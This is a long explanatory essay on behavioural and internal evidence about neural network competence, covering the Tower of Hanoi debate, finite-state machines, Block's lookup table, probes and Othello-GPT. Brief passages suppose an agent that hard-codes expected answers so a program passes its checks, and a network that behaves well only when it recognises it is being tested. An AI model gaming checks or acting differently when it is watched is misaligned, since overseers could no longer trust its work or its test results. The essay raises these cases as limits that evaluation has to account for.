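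Output limits are a weaker explanation for the Tower of Hanoi. Eight disks take 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens by Lawsen's own estimate of 10 per move, and the models could write 64,000. Lawsen therefore argues that models stop before reaching the limit, and quotes one that did so to avoid a long answer. But stopping early doesn't explain a wrong move, and Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came at around move 40.

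Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the length explanation by asking for a few moves at a time. Gemini 2.5 Pro still began to fail at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse and often got stuck in loops. Asking for the solution in pieces may have added another demand, since the model had to work out the next moves from a half-finished position.

Lawsen removed the long answer in a different way, by asking for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. Several models did very well, though in only a few trials. But this program is a standard textbook exercise, and a model can write it without being able to carry out the moves, so the task leaves much of the disputed ability untested.

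### Finding a method and carrying it out

Shojaee and colleagues also put a solution method in the prompt, and the models still failed at about the same problem size. Not knowing the method was therefore probably not the main cause of the failure, but this result doesn't explain why the models couldn't follow it.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, also gave models the plan and the knowledge needed for long tasks. They attribute the failures to mistakes in execution. Models made more mistakes when the text they were continuing already contained their earlier mistakes. Larger models had the same problem, but reasoning before answering reduced it.

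Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, argue that small internal errors add up over a long task until one produces a wrong token. They gave three models from 2025 a simple rule for moving ten disks, with the labels shuffled so that a memorised solution wouldn't help. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew. Their formula for accuracy is

accuracy = γ(q/2, q / (2rc²)) / Γ(q/2),

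where c is the length of the task, r is a noise rate, q is roughly the number of ways to go wrong, and γ and Γ are the incomplete and complete gamma functions. If q is 2, this becomes

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (rc²)).

If rc² is 0.2 for some number of disks, accuracy is 99%. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, which roughly quadruples rc². Accuracy then drops to 71%, 27% and 7% with one, two and three extra disks. A constant noise rate can therefore produce what looks like a sudden loss of ability.

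The good fit only modestly supports this explanation, because a formula with two adjustable numbers can fit many falling curves. A version in which errors build up more slowly fitted about as well. The formula also failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition until the researchers told the model which method to use. Raju and Netrapalli ran a more direct test with multiplication. They suspected that the models were confusing similar digits, so they had the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash label each digit with its place in the number. Flash then did better than before, and better than the larger Pro did with an ordinary prompt. But the labels also changed the method of multiplication, which may account for some of the gain.

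*LEAD* (2026) describes a comparison that could distinguish between the remaining explanations for failure on the Tower of Hanoi. The model is given the strategy in both versions of the task, but in one it writes the whole solution, and in the other it sees only the current position and writes a single move. A model that does well on single moves but badly on the whole solution can apply the strategy but can't keep doing so over a long answer. A model that does badly on both has trouble applying the strategy at all.

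Part of the dispute is about what counts as reasoning. If reasoning means finding a method, a model's failure to carry out hundreds of steps it was given is weak evidence about its reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues also count following the steps as reasoning, so they treat the same failure as a failure to reason. Defining the ability precisely before the test would have avoided much of this argument.

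Marcus thinks a Tufts University study of models that control robots supports the Apple paper. The best of these models succeeded 34% of the time with three blocks, and none succeeded with four. A hybrid with a separate planning program succeeded 95% of the time with three blocks and 78% with four. But the robot models had to see and move the blocks as well as plan, and they failed most of the time even with three. The models in the Apple paper solved small puzzles well, so it isn't clear that the two studies show the same kind of failure.

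Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) covers both the dispute and the later successes of reasoning models. These models won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in May 2026 one from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in a single attempt. The puzzle failures therefore can't support a general claim that such models can't solve hard problems. They still support the narrower finding that several models from 2025 made mistakes in long lists of moves even when given the method. Quanta Magazine describes the science of what these models are doing as far from settled.

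### Fair comparisons with people

Marcus also writes that people who master the Tower of Hanoi find more robust solutions. A fair test of this claim would require people to write down all 255 moves for eight disks without touching the disks or correcting mistakes. Many people who understand the puzzle well would probably make a mistake.

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that people and machines face different limits, so a difference in their scores may be weak evidence of either's underlying competence. Firestone proposed "species-fair" comparisons, for example by giving a machine the limits of human vision or restricting people to the labels available to the machine.

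People and models may also be prepared differently for a test. Andrew Lampinen re-examined a study in which language models seemed worse than people at handling sentences with nested clauses. The people had received training, while the models got no examples. With a short prompt containing a few examples, the larger models did better than the people.

People can also fail a test for reasons unrelated to the concept being tested. In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) showed 150 people three examples of each of 18 kinds of pattern and asked them to sort new ones. The most common answer was correct only 63% of the time, largely because people had trouble telling clean edges from fuzzy ones. Lovering and Pavlick note that mistaking a cat for a skunk doesn't mean someone lacks the concept of a cat.

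The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe overlooking auxiliary demands as one form of anthropocentric bias. A task that seems simple to people may contain demands that are hard only for a machine, and a human tester can easily miss them. If a model gets examples, a second attempt or a simpler answer format, the people it is compared with should get something equivalent, and vice versa.

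### When every failure has an excuse

If a tester can always blame a failure on the task's format, length or wording, no failure will count against the claim that a network is competent. A reasonable rule is to name the suspected cause in advance, remove it, and check whether the network then succeeds.

Suppose a network fails a task, and a tester starts with a 40% probability that it lacks the ability and 20% for each of three other causes. Removing the true cause restores success 90% of the time, and any other change does so 5% of the time. If the tester removes the three causes one by one and the network keeps failing, the probability that it lacks the ability rises from 40% to 49%, then 62%, then 86%. Each explanation that fails its test therefore makes it harder to argue that the network has a hidden ability. The calculation leaves out causes that nobody has thought of, so the real probability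 should be somewhat lower.

A change to the task must not supply the answer. A tester can check this by making the same change for a system known to lack the ability, such as an untrained network. If its score rises just as much, the new task no longer tests the ability. Two causes of failure can also act together, so that removing only one does not raise the score. A tester who suspects this should say so beforehand and remove both at once.

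### Working through one failed task

In an example with invented numbers, a classifier recognises 92% of cows on grass but only 30% of cows on beaches, and someone concludes that it has no usable information about the animal itself. Length limits and misread instructions can't explain the failure, because the classifier gives a single label and reads no instructions. The tester decides in advance that a score of at least 80% will count as recovery, then makes one change at a time.

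| Suspected cause | Change | Cows recognised | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty items | Keep only beach photographs in which three people all see a cow | 32% | Reject |
| Answer format | Accept "ox" and "bull" as well as "cow" | 39% | Reject as the main cause |
| Unfamiliar light or camera angle | Keep only beach photographs with ordinary light and angles | 36% | Reject as the main cause |
| Reliance on the background | Paste the same cows onto grass | 88% | Accept |
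| An effect of the pasting itself | Paste the same cows onto other beaches | 31% | Reject |
| Information about the animal present but not passed on | Retrain only the last layer, using cows and other objects in many settings but no beaches | 84% | Accept if the controls hold |

The last row needs two controls. The retrained classifier must not label empty beaches "cow", and the same retraining must not work on a network with random weights. If both conditions hold, the earlier layers had learned enough about the animal to recognise it on sand, and the original last layer relied too much on the background. It would then be wrong to conclude that the network had no usable information about the animal. That information might still be the texture of the hide rather than the outline. The tester could check this by showing the retrained classifier cows covered in mud.

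## Deciding what a success shows

Suppose the retrained cow classifier recognises cows on sand, cows in mud and every other cow the tester shows it. It might still fail on a picture nobody tried. Even if the tester could try every possible picture, networks with very different internal workings could all get a perfect score.

### Two turnstiles

In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore asked what an outsider can learn about a machine with a finite number of states by giving it inputs and watching its outputs. He proved that for any finite set of experiments on such a machine, some other machine would give the same results but behave differently on a further experiment. Vaandrager and Melse (2024) explain why in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*. If the longest test has N inputs, a second machine can copy the first for N inputs and then behave differently.

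The second machine can be simple. Turnstile A has two states, locked and unlocked. A coin unlocks it, and further coins change nothing. If it is unlocked, pushing the bar lets a visitor through and locks it again. Turnstile B works the same way except that a third coin in a row locks it, so it needs one more state to count the coins. Starting from locked, the two give the same outputs on all 14 sequences of up to three inputs. They first differ on coin, coin, coin, push, when A lets the visitor through and B doesn't.

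If two machines with n and m states differ, they differ on some sequence of at most n + m − 1 inputs. A tester who knows that a turnstile has at most three states only needs to compare it with A on the 16 sequences of four inputs. Without a known limit on the number of states, no finite set of tests is enough, because a turnstile that locks on the fortieth coin would pass every test with fewer than 40 coins in a row.

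The cost of a complete test rises steeply with the limit. For one standard method, *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) gives an upper bound on the number of tests that grows in proportion to

n² × k^(e + 1),

where n is the number of states the machine should have, k the number of possible inputs and e the number of extra states the tester allows for. With two inputs, each extra state doubles the bound. With the eight compass directions of the Manhattan taxi, it multiplies the bound by eight. Vaandrager and Melse point out that a single yes-or-no variable inside a machine can double its number of states. Ten such variables could turn a two-state turnstile into one with 2,048 states, and the bound would rise by a factor of 2^2046.

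They propose a different assumption, that every state lies within a few inputs of a state the tester already knows how to reach. Turnstile B satisfies it, since its extra state is one coin beyond "unlocked". This assumption allows far more states for the same effort, and two existing methods of building tests catch every fault that fits it. But the assumption excludes a machine like a combination lock, which does something unusual only after one long, exact sequence of inputs.

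Testers of neural networks rarely have a useful limit of either kind. The chess networks that began to fail abruptly after 150 moves are a real case of a difference that appears late, and no shorter game would have exposed it. A classifier has no memory from one picture to the next, but there are about 10^236 possible black-and-white images of 28 × 28 pixels, and its answers on some don't logically determine its answers on the rest. Anyone who generalises from a few thousand pictures assumes that the network follows a fairly simple rule. That assumption is often reasonable, but the test results alone can't prove it.

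Moore found another limit, which *Inexhaustible uncertainty* compares to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. In some machines, any two states can be told apart by some experiment, but no single experiment can reveal which state the machine started in. The following machine, with two buttons and a lamp, has this property.

| State | Lamp | Next state after button 0 | Next state after button 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
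| P | off | S | R |
| Q | off | P | R |
| R | off | S | S |
| S | on | Q | Q |

Suppose the machine starts in P. If the tester presses 0 first, it goes to S, as it would have from R. If the tester presses 1 first, it goes to R, as it would have from Q. Either way, the first press leaves one alternative that no later press can rule out. A tester who has a copy of a network can avoid this problem by restarting it and trying the other input. Pfungst couldn't return Hans to an earlier state, and someone testing a model on a company's servers may not be able to reset the model either.

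### A table of every conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that responding well to every possible input would not show that a machine is intelligent. He was arguing against the view that intelligence is just the capacity to give sensible replies to any series of remarks. Earlier objections to such views had shown that an intelligent being might not act intelligently, for example because it was paralysed or hiding its ability. They had not given an example of an unintelligent being that could act intelligently whatever anyone said to it.

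Block's example is a machine that looks up its replies. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, sets out the argument in detail, and its steps are roughly these:

1. A typed conversation lasts at most an hour, so there are only finitely many possible conversations.
2. Programmers list all those in which the machine's side sounds sensible.
3. After each remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins in the same way and types its next line.
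4. It therefore replies sensibly to anything the judge might type.
5. A machine that only searches a list is not intelligent. Block gives it "the intelligence of a toaster" and credits the rest to its programmers.
6. Whether behaviour is intelligent therefore depends partly on the processing that produces it.

Block claims only that some kinds of internal processing don't count as intelligent. He says it would be chauvinism to deny that Martians were intelligent if they acted just like us but their minds worked differently.

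McDermott notes that the argument depends on the time limit, because without it no finite table would be enough. The judges must also not compare their conversations, or they might notice that all of them came from the same table. The table also has to include delays, because a person takes longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, and answering both at the same speed would reveal that the speaker was a machine.

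One reply is that nobody could build the table. If a remark can have 500 characters, drawn from a set of 30, there are more than 10^738 possible opening remarks alone. McDermott cites Copeland and Proudfoot, who argue that Turing needed his test to work only for machines in the actual world, and Dowe and Hajek, who would require a program to be of reasonable size as well as pass. In practice, a network's file is too small to hold a table of every conversation, or every chess game, so if the network does well on enough of them it must be using something more compact. A size limit helps testers here for the same reason it did with the turnstiles.

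McDermott directs his own reply at step 5. Suppose cognitive scientists wrote a program that modelled a human mind. An automatic procedure could work out the program's response to every possible conversation and store the results in a table, much as programmers sometimes store answers to avoid recomputing them. The table would be an optimised version of the program, and McDermott thinks we should credit it with whatever mental states we credited to the original. Someone could object that all the thinking happened while the procedure was filling in the table. Either way, the program and the table have the same outputs but work differently.

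Suppose a table listed every taxi route in Manhattan with its legal continuations. Two routes to the same corner, with the same destination, would have separate entries with the same contents. The table would therefore get a perfect score on the compression test, although nothing in it treats the two routes as leading to one place, as a single map would. This difference is enough to matter for a claim about representation, whether or not the table is intelligent. If the city closed a street, someone would have to correct the table's entry for every route that could still use that street, whereas one correction might be enough in a system with a single map.

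### Changing the inside without changing the output

Ordinary networks can also differ inside without differing in their outputs, and for the simplest ones a short proof shows how. A linear network only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. With two layers, it turns an input x into a hidden state h = W₁x and then into an output W₂h, where W₁ and W₂ are matrices, or grids of weights. Choose any matrix G that has an inverse G⁻¹, meaning a matrix that undoes its effect. Replace W₁ with GW₁ and W₂ with W₂G⁻¹. The hidden state becomes Gh, but the output is

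(W₂G⁻¹)(GW₁)x = W₂(G⁻¹G)W₁x = W₂W₁x,

the same as before, for every possible x.

For example, writing each matrix row by row, let

W₁ = [1 0; 0 1], W₂ = [1 1; 1 −1], G = [2 1; 1 1], G⁻¹ = [1 −1; −1 2].

The original network outputs the sum and the difference of its two inputs. The new weights are GW₁ = [2 1; 1 1] and W₂G⁻¹ = [0 1; 2 −3].

| Input | Original hidden state | New hidden state | Output of both networks |
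|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (3, 1) | (7, 4) | (4, 2) |
| (1, 3) | (1, 3) | (5, 4) | (4, −2) |

Each hidden unit copies one input in the original network but mixes the two inputs in the new one. The hidden states for the two inputs are also much more alike in the new network, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 compared with 0.60 in the original. Both networks' hidden states contain the same information, because G⁻¹ turns the new states back into the original ones. A linear probe could therefore recover the inputs from either network.

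Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, found every set of weights that lets a two-layer linear network fit its training data as well as possible. The hidden states can take almost any arrangement and include information that the output ignores. In one example, the network places items in a hierarchy, and its hidden states form the shape of an elephant when plotted as points.

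They did something similar with a nonlinear network trained to read handwritten digits. They adjusted its weights until its hidden activity for 1,024 training images, displayed together, looked like a picture of two elephants. The network still gave every training image the same label as before.

They also investigated when such differences matter. Noise in the inputs affects our two small networks equally, because its effect depends only on the product W₂W₁. Noise in the weights doesn't. If we add 0.1 to the bottom-right weight of the second layer and enter (3, 1), the second output changes by 0.1 in the original network and by 0.4 in the new one. With suitably scaled random noise in all the weights, the part of the expected error that depends on the choice of weights is proportional to

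(sum of squared hidden activity) + (sum of squared second-layer weights).

For the two inputs in the table, this is 24 in the original network and 120 in the new one. Braun and colleagues prove that the linear networks most robust to noise in their weights all have the same pattern of similarities between hidden states, and that the training data fully determine this pattern. Neither robustness to input noise nor accuracy on new data guarantees that pattern.

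Nonlinear networks behaved similarly. Braun and colleagues modified digit-recognition networks without changing their outputs, for example by rescaling units or adding units that had no effect. The modified networks were just as accurate on new digits, but most lost accuracy faster than the originals as noise was added to their weights.

A perfect test score therefore doesn't determine how a network's hidden states are arranged, but other facts about the network can narrow down the possibilities. Training that favours small weights may also favour orderly hidden states. Braun and colleagues analyse which solutions exist, not how often training finds the strange ones. Their digit-reading network had orderly hidden states after normal training, and they used a separate procedure to produce the elephant-shaped arrangements.

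### The same skull drawn in two ways

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, argue that ordinary training can itself lead to disordered representations. They compared two networks that each draw a single picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position as input and outputs that pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the picture, which therefore shows the network's entire behaviour.

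The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Visitors saw 15 images at a time and chose one or more as parents, and a program made altered copies of the networks that produced them for the next generation. The site set no target, and visitors chose whatever they found interesting. Kumar and colleagues then gave a layered version of the same design random weights and trained it in the usual way to reproduce the skull, and the two pictures look identical.

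They could also draw the activity of each hidden unit as a picture. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared early and lasted through the later layers, and separate units corresponded to features such as the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, the pictures formed an irregular patchwork, and the two sides of the skull matched only at the output.

Next, they varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. Changing some weights in the bred network opened the skull's mouth or made it wink. In the trained network, changing any weight distorted the picture in ways that made no obvious sense.

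Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate pieces do the same job, such as drawing the two sides of a symmetrical face. It is entangled because changing one thing also changes others that should be independent of it. They hypothesise that training a network towards a fixed goal tends to produce such representations, even in large models, and that these make it harder to learn or create new things.

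The skulls are good evidence that two networks can behave the same way and be organised very differently, but much weaker evidence about large models. Picbreeder's visitors chose among altered copies of networks over many generations, so they may have favoured networks that small changes altered in appealing ways, which is the quality that varying the weights tests for. The trained network was rewarded only for matching one picture, not for producing sensible variations. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work in which the breeding algorithm also produced needlessly complicated networks when given a fixed picture as its target. The fixed target may therefore matter more than the training method.

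A network that draws only one skull also has little to gain from a general rule about skulls. A large model sees many related examples, and one rule may be the easiest way to fit them all. Kumar and colleagues call their setting a toy domain and suggest training a network on many skulls as a future experiment. To check some other explanations, they tried a more standard kind of unit and varied weights in random combinations instead of one by one, and the disorder remained both times. They found the same contrast with two other pictures.

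Their evidence from language models is less convincing. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers all three times it was asked, but three times gave the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10. Kumar and colleagues take this as clear evidence that it used different procedures for the two sums. But a model with a single procedure for adding could give the same answers if it sometimes misread a number in the question about animals. The two skulls are also a reason to be wary of inferring internal organisation from a few outputs. GPT-4 got both questions right, but as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge, it could have acquired either one general procedure or separate procedures that all worked.

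Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, argues on theoretical grounds that training for predictive accuracy systematically produces fractured representations, but reports no experiments.

### When the probabilities nearly match

A tester can learn more by looking at the probability of every possible answer than by looking only at the answer a network chooses. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study how far such probabilities determine a network's last hidden state. In many classifiers and language models, that state is a list of M numbers, f(x), and each possible answer y has its own list, g(y). The probability of an answer is

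p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / (sum of the same expression over all answers),

where the dot means multiplying the lists number by number and adding up the results.

An identifiability result shows how much of a model's inside its outputs determine. The one that Nielsen and colleagues start from has two conditions:

- The two networks give exactly the same probability to every answer on every input.
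- The hidden states vary in all M directions, and so do the lists for the answers. This is the diversity condition, and it requires more than M possible answers.

If both hold, then f(x) = A f′(x) for some invertible matrix A, where f and f′ are the last hidden states of the two networks. These states can differ only in the way that G allowed in the 2 × 2 example, so a linear probe can read the same information from either network. The language model GPT-2 easily has enough possible answers, with about 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand numbers in its hidden state. A classifier that answers only "cow" or "not a cow" doesn't have enough, unless its last hidden state is a single number.

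No tester can check every input, and two separately trained networks practically never match exactly. Nielsen and colleagues therefore asked whether a near match is enough, and proved that it isn't if one measures the match by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL divergence is a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. It is 0 when they are identical, and it gives little weight to answers to which both networks assign very low probabilities.

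Suppose one network gives a photograph probabilities of 99.8% for "cat", 0.19% for "dog" and 0.01% for "truck", and another network swaps the last two probabilities. The KL divergence between their outputs is only about 0.005. But the first network gives "dog" 19 times the probability of "truck" and the second does the reverse, which suggests that cats have very different neighbours in the two networks' representations.

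The proof uses the same idea. Nielsen and colleagues construct two networks that arrange the possible answers in different orders, then lengthen the lists g(y), which makes both networks more confident. The unlikely answers soon have almost no probability, so the order hardly affects the divergence.

| Length of the answer lists | KL divergence | Similarity of hidden states (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
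| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

They also found different arrangements in networks trained on a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One network placed trucks between cars and ships, and another placed them between cars and horses, though their losses on the test photographs were almost equal (1.19 and 1.18). This is evidence that equally good networks can differ internally, but the outputs of these two also differed substantially, with a KL divergence of more than 1.1. The networks also had to fit ten classes into a hidden state of only two numbers, which may have made different arrangements more likely.

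Nielsen and colleagues then defined a stricter distance, which compares the logarithms of the probabilities and so accounts for the unlikely answers. If two networks are close by this measure, their last hidden states must be similar, apart from a linear change. This guarantee is weak because, with M numbers in the hidden state, it applies only if the distance is below 1/(2M), and the photograph classifiers were too far apart to qualify. In simpler tests with artificial data, wider networks tended to be closer by this measure and to have more similar hidden states. These results concern only the last layer, so the earlier layers could still differ.

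A tester can still use the idea without the theorem by recording how a network ranks the wrong answers. Two classifiers that both label a picture a truck may differ in their second choices.

### What better tests can rule out

Success is still informative. If every route from the input to the output passes through a layer, that layer must contain whatever information the output contains. A classifier that correctly identifies the breed of every cow in a varied collection must therefore have information in any such layer about breed, or at least about something that goes with breed throughout the collection.

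Success on a more detailed task can establish more. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) call two representations functionally similar for a task if neither contains information about the correct answer that the other lacks. They prove that two representations that are functionally similar for a detailed task are also functionally similar for any simpler task whose answers follow from the detailed ones. For example, if they are functionally similar for identifying an animal's breed, they are also functionally similar for identifying whether it is a cow. The reverse isn't always true, because a cow detector may discard the information that distinguishes a Jersey from a Holstein. The most detailed task is to reconstruct the whole input, and representations that are functionally similar for that task are also functionally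 similar for every task whose answers depend only on the input.

The result concerns what information a representation contains, regardless of how that information is arranged, so the two hidden states in the 2 × 2 example would count as the same. Almudévar and Ortega also consider what a reader of limited ability can extract. Two representations may count as different for a reader that can only rotate one to match the other, but as the same for a reader that can also stretch it.

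Behavioural tests can also distinguish between strategies that earn the same score. In *Position*'s terms, a score fails to identify a property, such as an agent's strategy, if two agents can have the same score but differ in that property. Suppose two agents each edit a buggy program so that it passes all the supplied checks. One writes in the expected answers for the failing cases, while the other corrects the underlying mistake. Inspecting their code changes would reveal the difference, and so would running the code on new cases.

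*Position* also cites work on simulated robots, in which simple rhythmic controllers that used no sensors did about as well on standard tests as some controllers trained by trial and error. When researchers added noise to the sensors, the trained controllers did much worse and the simple ones kept working. Researchers can learn a lot from such a test about whether a robot depends on its sensors, without inspecting the controller. But no such test can distinguish the two 2 × 2 networks, because they behave identically unless someone changes their weights.

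Some philosophers would say that in such a case there is nothing more to learn about what the systems believe or know. Daniel Dennett held that a system has a belief if treating it as a rational agent with that belief reliably predicts what it does. Block quotes Michael Dummett, who would credit a robot that behaved like a speaker with the same implicit knowledge of language as a person, however different its internal mechanisms. On views like these, a system's pattern of behaviour makes it true that it believes or knows something, so a sufficiently wide behavioural test directly examines what it believes or knows.

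Part of the disagreement is about what "representation" means. Two systems with the same behaviour can have different representations if a representation is an internal state, but not if it is a pattern of behaviour. People can often leave the question open if they only need correct outputs from an unchanged network. They need to know how the network works inside if they plan to retrain it or round its weights to save memory, because networks with identical outputs may respond very differently to the same change.

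### Networks that recognise a test

A network may also respond to signs in its input that it is being tested, such as an artificial scenario or a familiar format, and may behave well only when those signs are present. A network that always behaves well would give the same results on tests containing those signs, so adding more such tests can't distinguish the two. Tests that the network can't tell from ordinary use could distinguish them, but a tester may not know which signs it responds to. Unless there is good reason to think the network didn't detect the test, its success is evidence only about how it behaves when tested.

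## Adding evidence from inside the network

Looking inside a network gives a tester another way to distinguish explanations that predict the same outputs. The choice of tasks still matters, because the network has internal states only while it processes an input, and the tester chooses the inputs. Suppose a tester trains a probe to detect the cow's outline, using only ordinary photographs. The probe could detect the grass instead and still be right about most of them, so the tester may conclude that the network encodes the outline. The tester therefore needs to check the probe, like the classifier, on photographs of cows on beaches and of empty pastures.

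### Reading a feature

A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the numbers in an internal state. For the cow's outline, the steps are:

1. Collect photographs in which outline and background vary independently, and label each one by whether it contains the outline of a cow.
2. Run them through the network without changing its weights, and record the internal state h at one layer.
3. Find weights w and a constant b that bring 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b))) close to 1 for photographs with the outline and close to 0 for the rest.
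4. Measure the probe's accuracy on new photographs.
5. Repeat this at other layers.

The probe is itself a trained model, so a high score may partly reflect what the probe learned. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a check for probes that read properties of words, such as parts of speech. Each word is given a random label, the same wherever the word appears, and the same kind of probe is trained to predict these labels. The network was never trained on the random labels, so a probe that predicts them well must be good at memorising. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real property minus its accuracy on the random labels.

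For the cow classifier, one could give each animal a random label that stays the same in all its photographs. Suppose a flexible probe gets 97% on the outline and 93% on the random labels, while a linear probe gets 95% and 60%. The linear probe has a selectivity of 35 points and the flexible probe has 4, so the linear probe's score is better evidence that the network encodes the outline.

Probing an untrained network shows how much information was readable before training. This can be a lot, because random weights transform a picture but preserve much of its information. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, gave AlexNet pictures of large letters made up of small copies of another letter. When the network had random weights, probes on its last convolutional layer identified each of the two letters more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing.

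Training doesn't necessarily remove information that a task doesn't need, because removing harmless information does little to reduce the loss. When Hermann and Lampinen trained networks to classify pictures by shape, texture or colour, the other two features usually became harder to decode, but decoding accuracy stayed above chance. A probe can read a feature even if the next layer gives zero weight to the direction the probe uses, so a high selectivity score doesn't show that the feature affects the output.

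### Changing a feature

To find out whether the classifier uses the cow's outline, a tester could average the internal states for pictures with the outline, subtract the average for pictures without it, and add this difference to the state for an empty beach. If the classifier then answers "cow", its later layers respond to something in that difference.

The result also depends on which pictures were averaged. If all the cows stood on grass, the difference between the averages contains grass as well as outline, and adding it could produce the answer "cow" in a network that uses only grass. The tester should also try random changes of the same size, as Beckmann and colleagues did with the taxi network, and check that unrelated outputs stay the same. Very large changes are harder to interpret because they can produce states that no real picture would.

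The opposite intervention is to remove a feature and check whether performance drops. Varying the weights, as in the skull networks, is a less precise intervention because one weight may affect many features.

### Reading and editing an Othello board

In Othello, each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the current colours of the discs, which may have changed several times. The list of moves does not include these colours.

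Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained the two Othello networks that Vafa and colleagues later tested. The network trained on synthetic games chose an illegal move 0.01% of the time. To check for memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another network without games that began with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

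They then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the 27% or more for a network with random weights. A probe with one hidden layer got as few as 1.7% wrong on the trained network, but about 26% on the random one. If this more flexible probe had been computing the board from the moves itself, it should have done much better on the random network, which still carries information about the moves.

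Li and colleagues intervened by adjusting the network's internal states until the probe decoded a board with one disc changed. They compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the new board, counting both missing and extra moves as errors. On 1,000 boards, the network averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game could reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is especially informative because the network can't have memorised continuations for positions that never occur.

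Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a much simpler way to read the same network. They labelled each disc "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. A linear probe then got up to 99.6% of squares right, compared with about 75% when the labels were black and white. A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so to work out its colour, a probe has to combine its owner with whose turn it is, which a linear probe can't do with a weighted sum. The first linear probe had failed because its labels didn't match how the network encoded the board.

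The simpler reading also made the internal states easier to edit. Adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to them cut errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc cut errors from 2.73 to 0.02.

But the board doesn't explain all of the network's predictions. From about move 30, the network often had all the legal moves right before the layer where a probe could read the whole board correctly. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler cues may be enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and more of those are legal moves. Editing the board still worked in late positions, with 0.11 errors on average, so the network probably has more than one way to find legal moves. Testing only early positions would not have revealed this.

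### Many local rules

The next question was how the network works out the board and the legal moves. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) found many rules that each cover a small part of the board. One rule is that if a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to that player. This rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct its mistakes. In layers 4 to 6, individual neurons also detected about 75% of the 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal, with almost no mistakes.

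Lin and colleagues think the network's algorithm is just a collection of such rules, though they couldn't rule out a single compact algorithm alongside them. Their finding is consistent with the successful edits, since some of the rules compute the board that the probes read and others use that board to find legal moves. But it casts doubt on whether the network applies one general procedure to every square. Commenters pointed out that an eight-layer network can't replay up to 60 moves one after another, so many local checks in parallel may be close to the best it can do.

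Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search. Short decision trees accurately predicted the activity of 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 (R² above 0.7). For each square, they then switched off the neurons that detect one line of discs that makes a move there legal. They compared target positions, where that line made the move legal, with control positions, where a different line did. For squares outside the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of the target positions and 8% of the control positions. The neurons therefore help to apply the rule, but in most target positions something else kept the move's probability at a tenth or more of its original value.

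Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, found that the board representation can be broken down into a code for each square, a code for each colour and a matrix that combines them. The earlier linear probes can be recovered from these parts. These results suggest that the representation is more orderly than a list of unrelated directions. A network could well store the board in this systematic form and still compute it with many local rules.

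In November 2026, *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba) extended the probes to the rules. Linear probes could distinguish legal moves from illegal ones and identify which rule a move broke. Another detector measured how far the internal state shifted with each move, since the shifts tended to become smaller after an illegal move. It scored a random illegal move higher than a random legal one about 68% of the time. These results show that the network encodes legality, but Cao and colleagues did not test whether it uses this information, which they leave to future work.

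### A strong signal can be a minor one

Researchers often look first for the features that account for most of the variation in a network's internal states. Lampinen and colleagues tested whether such features are also the most important ones. They trained a small network on lists of 32 zeros and ones to give two separate answers:

easy feature = A

hard feature = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2,

where the letters stand for five of the inputs. The hard feature is 1 if an odd number of its four inputs are 1. Both answers mattered equally to the task, and the network learned both perfectly, as tests on new lists confirmed.

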